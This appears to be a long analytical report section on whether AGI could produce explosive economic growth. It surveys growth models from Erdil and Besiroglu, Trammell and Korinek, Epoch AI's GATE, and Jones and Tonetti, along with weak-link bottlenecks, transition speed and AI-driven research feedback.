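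Other estimates of *r* are higher. Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira pooled many studies and found that ideas get harder to find only slowly, but that extra research effort has strongly diminishing returns. Elsewhere in their paper, Erdil and Besiroglu adopt values based on this work, with λ and φ (in the notation used here) both equal to 0.2. That makes *r* equal to 1, so growth would accelerate with any positive *b*. However, the low λ also makes growth accelerate more slowly. With *b* at 1, growth would take 180 years to rise from 3% to 30%, instead of 124.

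The condition is fairly robust to these errors. If the true *r* is only 0.16, *b* has to exceed 0.84, so the condition still holds if land and other fixed inputs account for less than 16% of production. The speed of acceleration is much less certain.

A newer model divides research into sectors that help each other, as when better software speeds up chip design. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth explodes if two feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. Advances in one research sector speed up research in others, and higher output funds more research. In their simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if software research is fully automated and 5% of research elsewhere is automated. Most of that speed comes from AI improving AI, which the single equation for *A* leaves out.

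### Growth from the number of AI workers

Erdil and Besiroglu's other main model has no technological progress at all. Output depends on workers *L* and capital *K*:

*Y* = *A* × *L*<sup>0.7</sup> × *K*<sup>0.3</sup>

Here *A* is constant and *L* includes both human and AI workers. People save a share *s* of output and invest it in AI workers, which cost *c* dollars each to build, and in ordinary capital. Growth is fastest in the long run when 70% of investment goes to AI workers. Using American figures for 2019 (output of $20 trillion, capital of $70 trillion and 180 million workers), Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a long-run growth rate of about 1,262 × *s* / *c*<sup>0.7</sup>. This is at least 30% a year if

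*c* ≤ *s*<sup>10/7</sup> × $150,000.

| Cost per AI worker | Saving rate needed for 30% growth | Growth if people save 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 4% | 151% |
| $15,000 | 20% | 30% |
| $50,000 | 46% | 13% |
| $150,000 | 100% | 6% |

Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate is $15,000, which requires a saving rate of about 20%, similar to the rates of Western countries. At $150,000, people would have to invest everything they produced, which isn't feasible. At that level, even a saving rate of 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached, would produce growth of only 12%.

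The $15,000 is probably too low because it is close to the cost of one year of work, while the formula should use the full cost of building the worker. It comes from the price of the H100, then Nvidia's flagship data-centre chip, at $30,000 plus a deliberately high $30,000 for three years of electricity. Erdil and Besiroglu assume a level of use at which the chip performs 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second, and they take the human brain to perform about 10<sup>15</sup>. One chip therefore replaces 1.6 workers, at $37,500 per worker over three years, or $12,500 a year. The required saving rate is 38% at $37,500 per worker, or 23% if electricity is excluded.

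These are prices from 2024 or earlier. If the price of computing has kept halving every two and a half years, as Erdil and Besiroglu expected, $37,500 would have fallen to roughly $19,000 by late 2026. Their high-end estimate of the brain's computing needs is ten times their central one, and would offset about eight years of such price falls.

Depreciation, which the formula ignores, makes the condition stricter. A chip that lasts three years loses about a third of its value each year. With depreciation of 30% a year, the required saving rate doubles. At $37,500 per worker it would be 76%, which is unattainable. After ten more years of halving prices, the cost would be about $2,300 and the required rate, including depreciation, only 11%. In this model, the case for explosive growth is therefore weak for an AGI running on 2024 hardware and much stronger for one built in the mid-2030s.

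That holds only for work that doesn't require a physical body. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost about $100,000 each. Giving each $15,000 AI worker one such robot raises the required saving rate from 20% to 83%, before depreciation. Mass production could make robots far cheaper, but the model doesn't predict by how much.

A delay between the decision to invest and the arrival of working equipment also lowers the growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this effect as minor, but in their equations an average lag of one year reduces 30% growth to 24%, and a lag of three years reduces it to 19%.

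The model also holds the price of computing fixed however much people buy. At $15,000 each, one year of American saving would pay for about 270 million AI workers, more than the human workforce, and output would rise by nearly 90% in that year. But the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million of them. Orders that large would therefore push chip prices up, and growth would depend on how quickly the industry could build factories.

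Another criticism is that AI workers, unlike a growing human population, would add output without adding customers. Without new products, existing people would have to want far more of the old ones. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth harder if AI failed to speed up research. They reply that giving everyone the living standards of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology.

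### What the wider literature finds

The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek put many such models into a common framework. In Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, which they revised in 2025, the result depends mainly on whether machines can replace workers closely enough to drive growth on their own. If they can, the simplest case is

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

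where *L* is a fixed number of people and *B* their productivity. *A* now measures how many machines one machine can build in a year. Output eventually grows at the saving rate times *A*, less depreciation. At a saving rate of 20%, *A* has to be 1.5 for 30% growth, so a machine has to produce its own cost in about eight months. If technology keeps raising *A*, growth is super-exponential.

People might save less as they got richer, which would slow the process. Trammell and Korinek show that under the usual assumptions about how people value future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. For that to happen, extra consumption would have to lose its value unusually quickly as people got richer.

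Automating production greatly raises growth in almost every standard growth model, even without automated research. Automating research alone might speed up growth, but growth might also remain limited if researchers can't usefully work in parallel. A forecaster who assumes AI can do science but not physical work should therefore give explosive growth a lower probability than one who also assumes capable robots.

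Trammell and Korinek also add an input in fixed supply, which they call land. Long-run growth then equals productivity growth divided by land's share of output. They put the natural resource share below 5%. With a share of exactly 5% and productivity growth of 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year, compared with 1.5% in the same model before automation. That is more than ten times faster, but still below the 30% threshold. Reaching it would take productivity growth of 1.5% a year, or 3% if land's share were 10%.

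### Epoch AI's GATE model

Erdil and Besiroglu's models start from AI that can already replace workers. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, also simulates the period in which AI takes over human tasks. It has three linked parts:

- Investment pays for chips, and for research that makes chips and software more efficient.
- Computing power determines what fraction of work tasks AI can do, and how many "digital workers" are available to do them.
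- Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output, some of which pays for more chips.

An imaginary planner decides how much to invest in each to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how much computing power each stage of automation will take.

Growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its usual 3% a year during automation, according to Epoch AI's announcement of the model. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70%. They hadn't expected growth to rise so early, because the model treats tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so the tasks still left to humans should limit output.

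They then added three obstacles to see whether growth would slow down. Developers capture only part of the benefit of their research and so do less of it, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, and workers who lose their tasks never move to others. With all three obstacles, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and explosive growth arrives only around full automation. The obstacles therefore affect the threshold for explosive growth much more than the general prediction of faster growth.

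This test is narrow because investors in the modified version doubt that AI will automate everything, but *GATE* still assumes that it eventually will. That assumption is reasonable when estimating a probability conditional on AGI being built. The model also assumes that AI can do every task without robots. A forecaster whose definition of AGI covers only cognitive work should therefore treat its growth rates as too high.

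The model puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and far more than was actually invested. Potlogea and Ho contrast this with Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and its partners that was considered enormous. Such large investments make sense in the model because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to the owners of AI after full automation. Doubt about AGI could explain some of the gap, but adding both investors' doubts and the research obstacle to the model lowers investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing too little, but admit that investors may know of something the model leaves out. Since they can't identify the main cause of the mismatch, it is also a reason to trust the model's growth figures less.

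They also consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. According to the model's documentation, its outputs are conditional forecasts, not Epoch AI's own predictions, and some parameter settings cause calculation errors. The economist Ben Golub, whose largely favourable review Epoch AI published, objects that the model uses one fixed number for how far people and AI complement each other. AI that begins by helping experienced staff might later supervise or replace them, and Golub suspects many of the model's broad conclusions could change if this number varied.

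GATE also leaves out some things that would make growth faster, such as technological progress outside AI. Models that, like GATE, add workers and machines but no general technological progress often predict that growth levels off after full automation.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

All these models predict much faster growth, but their agreement is weaker evidence than several independent findings would be. They all assume that AI can replace labour and that investment can increase the amount of AI, and this shared assumption produces most of the acceleration.

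Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% credence in explosive growth and thinks a model is three times as likely to predict explosive growth if it would happen as if it would not. Three independent models that predict it would raise her credence to 92%. If all three predict it only because they share one assumption, they count as a single model, and her credence rises to 56%.

Building AGI would justify only part of this assumption, since billions of AI workers might still be too expensive or of little use. The models also come from a small group of researchers. Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho all worked on GATE, and Korinek reviewed Davidson's 2021 study before writing the 2026 paper with him.

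The models have also never been tested under the conditions they describe. Economists estimated their parameters from economies that grew by a few per cent a year and whose workers were all human. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model without technological progress, if each AI worker costs $15,000, the best long-run mix for the American capital stock of 2019 includes about 11 billion AI workers, or 60 times the human workforce. Nobody knows whether labour would still have an exponent of 0.7 in such an economy. Arguments about AI research depend on a similar extrapolation. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the conventional model uses past growth rates to infer whether self-improving AI would set off an explosion. Erdil and Besiroglu give this kind of extrapolation as one of their two reasons for avoiding high confidence.

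### Steady growth needs exact values

Many models that predict steady growth do so only if a parameter takes one exact value. In the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, the parameter φ has to be exactly zero, meaning that ideas get neither harder nor easier to find. With a constant number of researchers, growth slows towards zero if φ is slightly positive and accelerates without limit if it is slightly negative. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the true value were exactly zero.

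Semi-endogenous models don't need an exact parameter value for steady growth, but they do need the number of researchers to keep rising at a steady rate. Davidson points out that as population growth slows this century, these models predict slower economic growth, and he considers stagnation highly plausible. Once AI can replace workers, steady growth again requires an exact value, with *r* + *b* equal to 1.

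A forecaster therefore can't treat steady growth as the natural prediction of theory and explosive growth as a special case. Still, a model can give nearly steady growth for decades if its parameters are only close to the values that steady growth requires. Suppose growth in Romer's model starts at 2% a year and φ is −0.1 instead of zero. Growth would explode only after 500 years, and in 2100, 75 years from now, it would be about 2.4%.

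### Models that send output to infinity

When *r* + *b* exceeds 1, output in the semi-endogenous model becomes infinite at a finite date, as it does in Roodman's equation. Some critics conclude that such models can't be trusted. This difficulty is also part of why *GATE* leaves out the effect of AI on other technology. Including it would often make future consumption infinite, which the planner's calculation can't handle.

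Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resource limits must eventually stop growth, but argue that the forecast depends on whether this happens before growth reaches 30%. Fast growth is also possible in models where output never becomes infinite. Erdil and Besiroglu's model without technological progress gives a constant growth rate, which can be 30% or more if AI workers are cheap enough. Trammell and Korinek's model with land also keeps output finite at every date, but still raises growth more than tenfold.

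The reply is weaker for explosive growth that depends on the research feedback alone. With *r* at 0.32, λ at 1 and *b* at 1, output would have to rise about 13,000-fold for growth to go from 3% to 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that land would allow roughly a hundredfold increase if the economy used it no more efficiently than today, so the limit could stop the acceleration long before growth reached 30%. If cheap AI workers first raised growth to 10%, output would need to rise only 93-fold from there, which is just within the limit. If they raised it to 20%, the remaining rise would be about fivefold.

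## How tasks that resist automation limit growth

Growth models predict an explosion when machines can do all human work. If machines can do only most of it, growth may depend on the remaining tasks, such as bricklaying in the house-building example. Economists call such a task a weak link because it is necessary but stays slow or costly while other tasks improve. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to this idea.

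A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers' pay has risen with everyone else's, since otherwise barbers would have left for better-paid jobs. So haircuts have become more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones apply it to AI and argue that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

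### How a slow task comes to dominate

Suppose output needs two equally important tasks, one done by machines and one by people, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Total output is then 2 / (1/*M* + 1/*H*), where *M* and *H* are the amounts of each task. The table keeps *H* at 1 while *M* rises.

| Machine task (*M*) | Total output | Share of spending on the human task | Growth from a further 10% rise in *M* |
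|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 0.1% |

Output can never exceed 2, however good the machines become. Nearly all spending also goes to the human task, so the economy eventually grows only as fast as its slowest-growing part.

In a real economy, machines also take over new tasks, which raises their share of spending. Aghion and his co-authors showed that this can offset the Baumol effect for a long time, keeping growth and the shares of income going to workers and owners steady while automation continues. In their model, growth can stay limited even when machines do nearly everything, but it can explode if AI fully automates both production and research.

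Computers are the best evidence that the Baumol effect applies to information technology. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, note that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet computers' share of income in American private business rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share would have grown as it got cheaper.

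However, these computers needed people to direct them. Jones (2026) observes in the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix at great speed, but a person has to decide which matrix to invert. An AGI could make that decision too, so the falling share is good evidence about tools but much weaker evidence about replacements for workers. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia model machines that improve with the data they collect. In their model, the spread of automation to new tasks outweighs the Baumol effect, and the share going to machines rises even though tasks complement each other.

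### How large the jump in output can be

If people must always do some tasks, automation produces a level effect. Its size depends on *f*, the share of tasks that people still have to do, and *e*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Let ρ = (*e* − 1)/*e*, which is negative when *e* is below 1. The formula takes four steps.

1. Output is *Y* = (average of *y*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where *y* is the amount of each task. At first *N* workers do all the tasks and spread themselves evenly, which gives *Y* = *N* in suitable units.
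2. Machines take over all but a share *f* and make those tasks nearly free. Their *y* becomes enormous, so *y*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks to almost nothing and they stop limiting output.
3. The *N* workers crowd into the remaining tasks, each of which gets 1/*f* times as much labour as before.
4. Output becomes (*f* × (*N*/*f*)<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, which is *N* × *f*<sup>(1−ρ)/ρ</sup>.

Output therefore rises by a factor of *f*<sup>(1−ρ)/ρ</sup>, which equals (1/*f*)<sup>1/(1−*e*)</sup>. If a tenth of tasks stay human and *e* is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output rises by a factor of 0.1<sup>−2</sup> = 100. If a quarter stay human and *e* is 1/3, then ρ is −2 and the factor is 0.25<sup>−1.5</sup> = 8.

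At 30% growth a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 17.5 years and an eightfold rise about 8. If the transition took longer, growth would average less than 30%. The formula gives only the size of the jump. Its speed depends on how quickly firms install the machines.

| Share of tasks left to people | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.3 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.7 | 4 | 10 |
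| 25% | 5.7 | 7.2 | 16 | 102 |
| 10% | 18 | 27 | 100 | 2,150 |
| 3% | 80 | 150 | 1,100 | 120,000 |

Ten years of 30% growth multiply output by 13.8, so any combination in the table with a smaller factor fails a ten-year test of explosive growth, however fast the machines spread. Every combination could pass a one-year test, because even the smallest factor is well above 1.3. Weak links are therefore a much stronger objection to a lasting boom than to a short one.

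Jones and Tonetti get far smaller numbers from a similar exercise because they assume workers stay in their current tasks. In their version, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))<sup>*e*/(1−*e*)</sup>, where *s* is the automated tasks' share of GDP. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2% if *e* is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. Unlimited free cognitive labour, which they put at a third of GDP, would add 18%. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, quotes the essay's estimate that replacing cognitive labour would add 19%. The essay treats cognitive labour as half of all inputs, which implies that Jones now uses an *e* of about 0.2.

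In this version, the two examples above give factors of 10 and 2 instead of 100 and 8. The difference arises entirely because this version assumes that displaced workers, such as a lawyer replaced by a machine, never do anything else useful. That may be roughly right for the first year or two, but over decades people change jobs, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's full model.

If *e* is 0.3 and all the displaced cognitive workers move into physical jobs, doubling the labour there, output would rise by about 48% instead of 18%. If investment also made equipment so plentiful that it stopped limiting output, the rise would be about 3.2-fold, enough for four years of 30% growth but not for ten. Under the same assumptions, it would be sixfold with *e* at 0.5 and 26-fold with *e* at 0.7. If AGI does no physical work, ten years of explosive growth therefore depends on either a high elasticity or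 the arrival of robots.

### How well anyone knows these numbers

A commonly quoted range for the elasticity of substitution is 0.45 to 0.87, but it measures substitution between capital and labour, not between tasks. A firm can use more machinery either to do more of the tasks machines already do or to take over tasks that people used to do. Estimates for capital and labour include both responses, while *e*, the elasticity between tasks, includes only the first.

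Jones and Tonetti reason that the capital and labour figure must therefore be an upper limit for *e*. They cite a review of many studies that puts the figure at 0.3 on average, and two recent papers with ranges of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. From these, they choose 0.3 for *e*. They are right to treat the figure as an upper limit, but that doesn't establish how far below it the true value lies. If the limit is 0.3, their choice is the highest value *e* can take rather than a central estimate. If the limit is 0.7, *e* could be twice as high as they assume. If people still do a tenth of tasks, raising *e* from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the factor from 27 to more than 300.

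All these estimates also come from economies in which no input became nearly free. When one task costs a thousand times as much as another, firms have strong reasons to redesign the product to need less of the expensive task. A builder who can't find electricians might order prefabricated rooms with the wiring already installed. Such redesign would make the long-run elasticity higher than the one economists measure from small price changes.

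Nobody has measured the final value of *f*. Jones and Tonetti use an illustrative figure of 3% for the tasks that machines never take over. Elsewhere they mention 5% and give examples of work that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades: helping a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport.

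### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built the most detailed model of growth with weak links. Their model divides production into a fixed set of tasks that either people or machines can do, and firms hand a task to machines once that becomes cheaper. They first apply the model to the past, and estimate that machines in American private business have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. In the computer industry, the gap is 9.5 points.

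They also needed to know which tasks machines had taken over, and no statistical agency records that. So they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each one was in each decade. The automated share of tasks across private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

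This history implies that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since 1950 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after that year, because machines would have kept improving only at tasks that no longer limited growth. But the results depend heavily on the ChatGPT step, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". If the true automation rate is half their estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

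In the model's projections, research improves the machines, and automation speeds up research. The projections assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, investment of 20% of GDP and population growth of 1% a year. Returns to research are about a third, almost the same as Bloom's estimate for the American economy. In the slow version, machines across the economy keep improving at the rate they have in private business. In the fast version, they improve at the rate they have in the computer industry.

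| | Slow version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | just over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Explodes after 2100 | Infinite income around 2060 |
| If the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Rises very slowly towards 19% | Infinite income around 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks stay human for ever | Eventually falls towards 0.5% | Eventually falls towards 0.5% |

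So growth in their model explodes unless some essential tasks are never automated, but it takes a long time. In the slow version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than with constant growth. The three possible outcomes are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Even in the fast version, growth doesn't pass 30% until sometime between 2040 and 2060.

Jones and Tonetti warn in their March 2026 draft that its numbers may change, and they have changed between versions. A January version put the 2060 gain at 19%. At a Stanford reunion in May, Jones presented a revised fast version, called "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13%. He summed up the results by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly".

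How fragile is this? In the model, everything depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which plays the same part as *r* + *b* in the simpler research model. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. A rough formula for it is

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − *e*)) / initial growth rate.

For the slow version, the formula gives (0.5% + 1.7% / 0.7) / 3%, or about 0.98 (0.95 with the full parameter set). An automation rate of 1.75% instead of 1.7% would make it exactly 1, and if *e* were 0.5, it would be 1.3. Nobody can measure automation to within 0.05 percentage points, especially by asking a chatbot, so we can't tell from the model whether growth on the slow path would eventually explode.

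The predicted slowness is much more robust. Jones and Tonetti's approximation puts an explosion about 167 years away if Φ is 1.3 and initial growth is 2%. The result for this century depends less on the exact elasticity than on the assumption that machines keep taking over human work at roughly the old pace.

### What the forecast assumes about AGI

That assumption matters a great deal when estimating the probability of explosive growth if AGI is built. People still did 19% of the listed tasks in 2023. If machines took over 1.7% of the remainder each year, people would still be doing about 8% in 2075, or slightly less in the simulation, where the rate rises. If people still have to do several per cent of all tasks, AGI does not exist, at least if AGI includes physical work. The forecast of 2.5% growth in 2075 is therefore mostly a forecast that such AI will not be in use by then.

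Jones also argues in his essay that growth accelerates once the vast majority of weak links are automated, and that the time this takes delays the gains. The examples in his talk include self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years since a famous desert race in 2005, and radiology. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but there are more radiologists today, on higher pay, because their job includes much besides reading scans. Both cases support the view that AI able to do most of a job is worth far less than AI able to do all of it. They are a good reason to doubt claims that AGI is close, but they provide little evidence about the years after it arrives.

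Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a personal blog post responding to Jones, makes this objection. It argues that once robots can do general labour as well as a typical person, the elasticity between human and automated tasks stops mattering, and the remaining weak links are things like energy. Bayesian Investor expects such robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. The argument follows from its premise about robots, but the 2030 date is much less certain, because it rests largely on AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests, which Bayesian Investor assumes will carry over to physical work.

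Bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion, even while humans still do some tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's model with the 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough. Epoch AI's GATE model behaves similarly, which the level-effect formula helps explain. With GATE's elasticity of about 0.6, automating 30% of tasks raises output about 2.4-fold once workers have moved, compared with about 1.7-fold at Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. Either increase would be a remarkable boom if it happened within a few years.

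Some weak links would remain after AGI, even in research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list the inputs that could hold back AI that improves itself: human labour, data, and computing power for training, for running the models and for experiments. AGI would remove the limit on human labour but not the others. If more or better researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips for experiments, a million automated researchers may achieve little more than a thousand.

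Cunningham and his co-authors also made a rough estimate for present systems. They calculated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, the increase has been around 9% per point, though it seems to be rising. The 9% figure describes AI that still works alongside people, so it can't be applied to AGI, but it shows that automating part of research doesn't guarantee an acceleration.

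### Work that people want done by people

Even if AGI can by definition do every task, *f* could stay above zero because customers may still want people in some jobs. Spectators may prefer to watch human footballers even if robots play better, and some parents will want a human teacher regardless of test results. In his talk, Jones suggested that people may choose to value experiences that involve other people, such as art, music and sport.

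Human services that can't be automated would slow measured growth because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending when they calculate GDP growth. Suppose the output of everything that machines make grows by 40% a year, while the supply of human services stays fixed because the number of people does. If human services take 20% of spending, the economy grows by 32%. If they take half, it grows by 20%, which is below the 30% standard for explosive growth even though factories double their output about every two years.

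A preference for human services limits growth only if it is strong enough to last as the price gap between humans and machines widens, so that human services take an ever larger share of people's spending. Many people would rather talk to a human adviser, but fewer would insist on it if a machine were as good and cost a hundredth as much. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that those who raise this objection haven't taken seriously enough what it would mean for AI to replace workers flexibly across a wide range of tasks.

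Human services also differ in how many customers one person can serve. A singer can reach a billion listeners through recordings, so a preference for human singers does little to limit how much music people enjoy. A kindergarten teacher can look after perhaps twenty children. A preference for human workers would therefore limit growth most in care, teaching and personal service, but nobody has measured how much of today's spending on these services is for the human presence rather than the result.

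Investment is the other gap in the argument. Few people care whether a human made a chip, a solar panel or a robot's gearbox, and all of these count towards output. If people invest 20% of output and spend the rest on human services, investment goods would have to grow by 150% a year for the whole economy to grow by 30%. If they invest 60%, growth of 50% is enough. A preference for human work is therefore least able to prevent explosive growth early in a boom, when most new output goes into more machines. It limits growth more later, when people start to spend their new wealth on human services.

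## How fast automation could happen after AGI

If automation raises world output 10,000-fold in ten years, growth averages 151% a year. If the same rise takes eighty years, growth averages 12% a year, well below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu use the eighty-year case to illustrate the objection that AI may take over work too gradually for its effects to be concentrated in a short period. They find this objection more compelling than most.

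| Length of transition | Average growth if output rises 100-fold | Average growth if output rises 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 58% | 151% |
| 20 years | 26% | 58% |
| 30 years | 17% | 36% |
| 40 years | 12% | 26% |
| 80 years | 6% | 12% |

Average growth depends on how much output rises as well as how long the rise takes. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that, at present efficiency, land would limit the rise to about a hundredfold. With that limit, growth would average at least 30% a year only if the transition took no more than about 17.5 years.

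### The longest plausible transition

Erdil and Besiroglu consider an 80-year transition implausible and think 30 to 40 years is about the slowest it could be. They reason that some tasks will take far more computing power to automate than others, so there will be a gap between AI that first speeds up growth noticeably and AI that can do everything. At the largest plausible gap they find in detailed studies, the hardest tasks would need ten billion times as much training computation as the ones that first sped up growth. They argue that bigger budgets, better chips and better software would close even this gap fairly quickly.

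They don't show the calculation, but we can do it with growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. The computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, although one estimate for small models is only 1.5.

| Assumption | Years to cross ten orders of magnitude |
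|---|---|
| Training computation grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold | 9 |
| Spending stays flat, chip prices halve every 2.5 years and algorithms improve threefold | 17 |
| The same, but algorithms improve only 1.5-fold | 34 |
| The same, but algorithms don't improve at all | 83 |

The third row falls within the 30 to 40 years, and it isn't far-fetched. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growth in computing power, which limits on electricity and capital may slow. If spending levelled off, algorithms might also improve more slowly. For the transition to take eighty years, algorithmic progress would have to nearly stop, or the gap would have to be much larger than ten orders of magnitude. The second possibility is harder to rule out for physical work, and Erdil and Besiroglu themselves name general-purpose robotics as a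 plausible cause of a long delay.

This period also starts too early for a forecast conditional on AGI. It runs from AI's first noticeable effect on growth to full automation, so most of it comes before AGI exists. Once AI can do every task, the gap in computing needs has closed by definition. But firms still have to obtain enough chips and robots and reorganise their work around them, and the argument about training computation doesn't cover how long that takes.

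### Whether the gains come late

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that a slow transition could end in a burst of growth. When tasks complement each other, automating the last ones adds the most value, because they have limited how much the other tasks could produce.

Suppose machines take over an equal share of the original tasks each year for 80 years and do a hundred times as much of each task as people did. Workers don't move between tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output doubles in the first 40 years, growing less than 2% a year. It grows by more than 30% in each of the last three years and more than doubles in the final year. If the transition takes 30 years instead, growth exceeds 30% in each of the last four years.

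Late gains therefore make it much easier to reach explosive growth for a single year. They help less with reaching it for ten years in a row, although growth would average 42% over the last decade of the 30-year transition.

The burst depends on machines taking over the last tasks as quickly as the first. Jones and Tonetti estimate that each year machines take over about 1.7% of the tasks humans still do. At that pace, with the other assumptions unchanged, automation never adds more than about 1.7% a year to output, so there is no burst.

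How fast automation happens after AGI depends on why people still do the remaining tasks. If people do them because AI can't, AGI removes that obstacle everywhere at once, and a burst of automation becomes likely. If people do them because robots are scarce or expensive, people will keep doing them until factories have made enough robots.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI could shorten the transition by doing the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how better AI expands the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI. Older technologies have similar loops. Better chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. But ideas get harder to find, so progress accelerates by itself only if better AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

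The 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues extends this condition to several fields of research that speed each other up. Suppose the fields are software and chips, and a 1% improvement in either speeds up work in its own field by 0.6% and in the other by 0.5%. Neither field can accelerate alone, because 0.6% is less than the 1% needed to keep its percentage growth steady. But if both improve by 1%, work in each speeds up by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. In general, growth accelerates only if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects exceeds 1.

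The same can happen between companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when organisations share improvements, AI research as a whole can amplify itself even if no single organisation's research does.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI must boost AI research to sustain progress without more people or chips. In a year when algorithms become three times as efficient, their figures imply a gain of about seven points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, and they assume that steady progress requires it to keep growing that fast. Each seven-point gain would therefore have to triple effective research effort, which gives their threshold of about 15% per point. Recent systems have not reached it.

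The threshold could be higher, because total research effort may be growing more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort were growing fivefold while algorithms still improved threefold, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 23%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold research back. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Progress accelerates without extra chips or researchers only if both of these ratios exceed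 1:

efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / ((1 − *e*)β)

Here λ measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. As before, *e* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

Tadepalli estimates an efficiency return of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and a capability return of 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Progress accelerates in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency improvement, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

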